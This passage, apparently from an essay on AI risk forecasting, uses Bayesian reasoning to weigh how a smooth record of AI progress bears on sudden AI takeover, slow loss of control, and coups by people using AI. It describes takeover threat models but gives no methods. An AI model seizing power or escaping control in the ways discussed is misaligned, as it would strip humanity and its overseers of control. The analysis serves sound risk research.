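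The worked example's 30% chance of a smooth record under sudden takeover could be an average of two views. On the first, a jump could come at any time, and on the second, it can come only after AI takes over AI research. If each view starts at 10%, and a smooth record has a 10% chance under the first and a 50% chance under the second, then seeing one lowers the first view to 1.9% and the second only to 9.3%. The second view then makes up most of the remaining probability of sudden takeover, so another smooth year would lower that probability much less than the last one did.

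A seizure of power by people using AI is harder to classify. A general or a company executive might use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who could have refused to help, and might do so after years of smooth progress. The public, rather than all of humanity, would then suddenly lose control without a sudden takeoff. If a smooth record is as probable on this hypothesis as on slow loss of control, evidence against a sudden takeover by AI raises the probability of both in the same proportion, and the argument from smooth curves to slow loss of control supports preparing against coups equally well.
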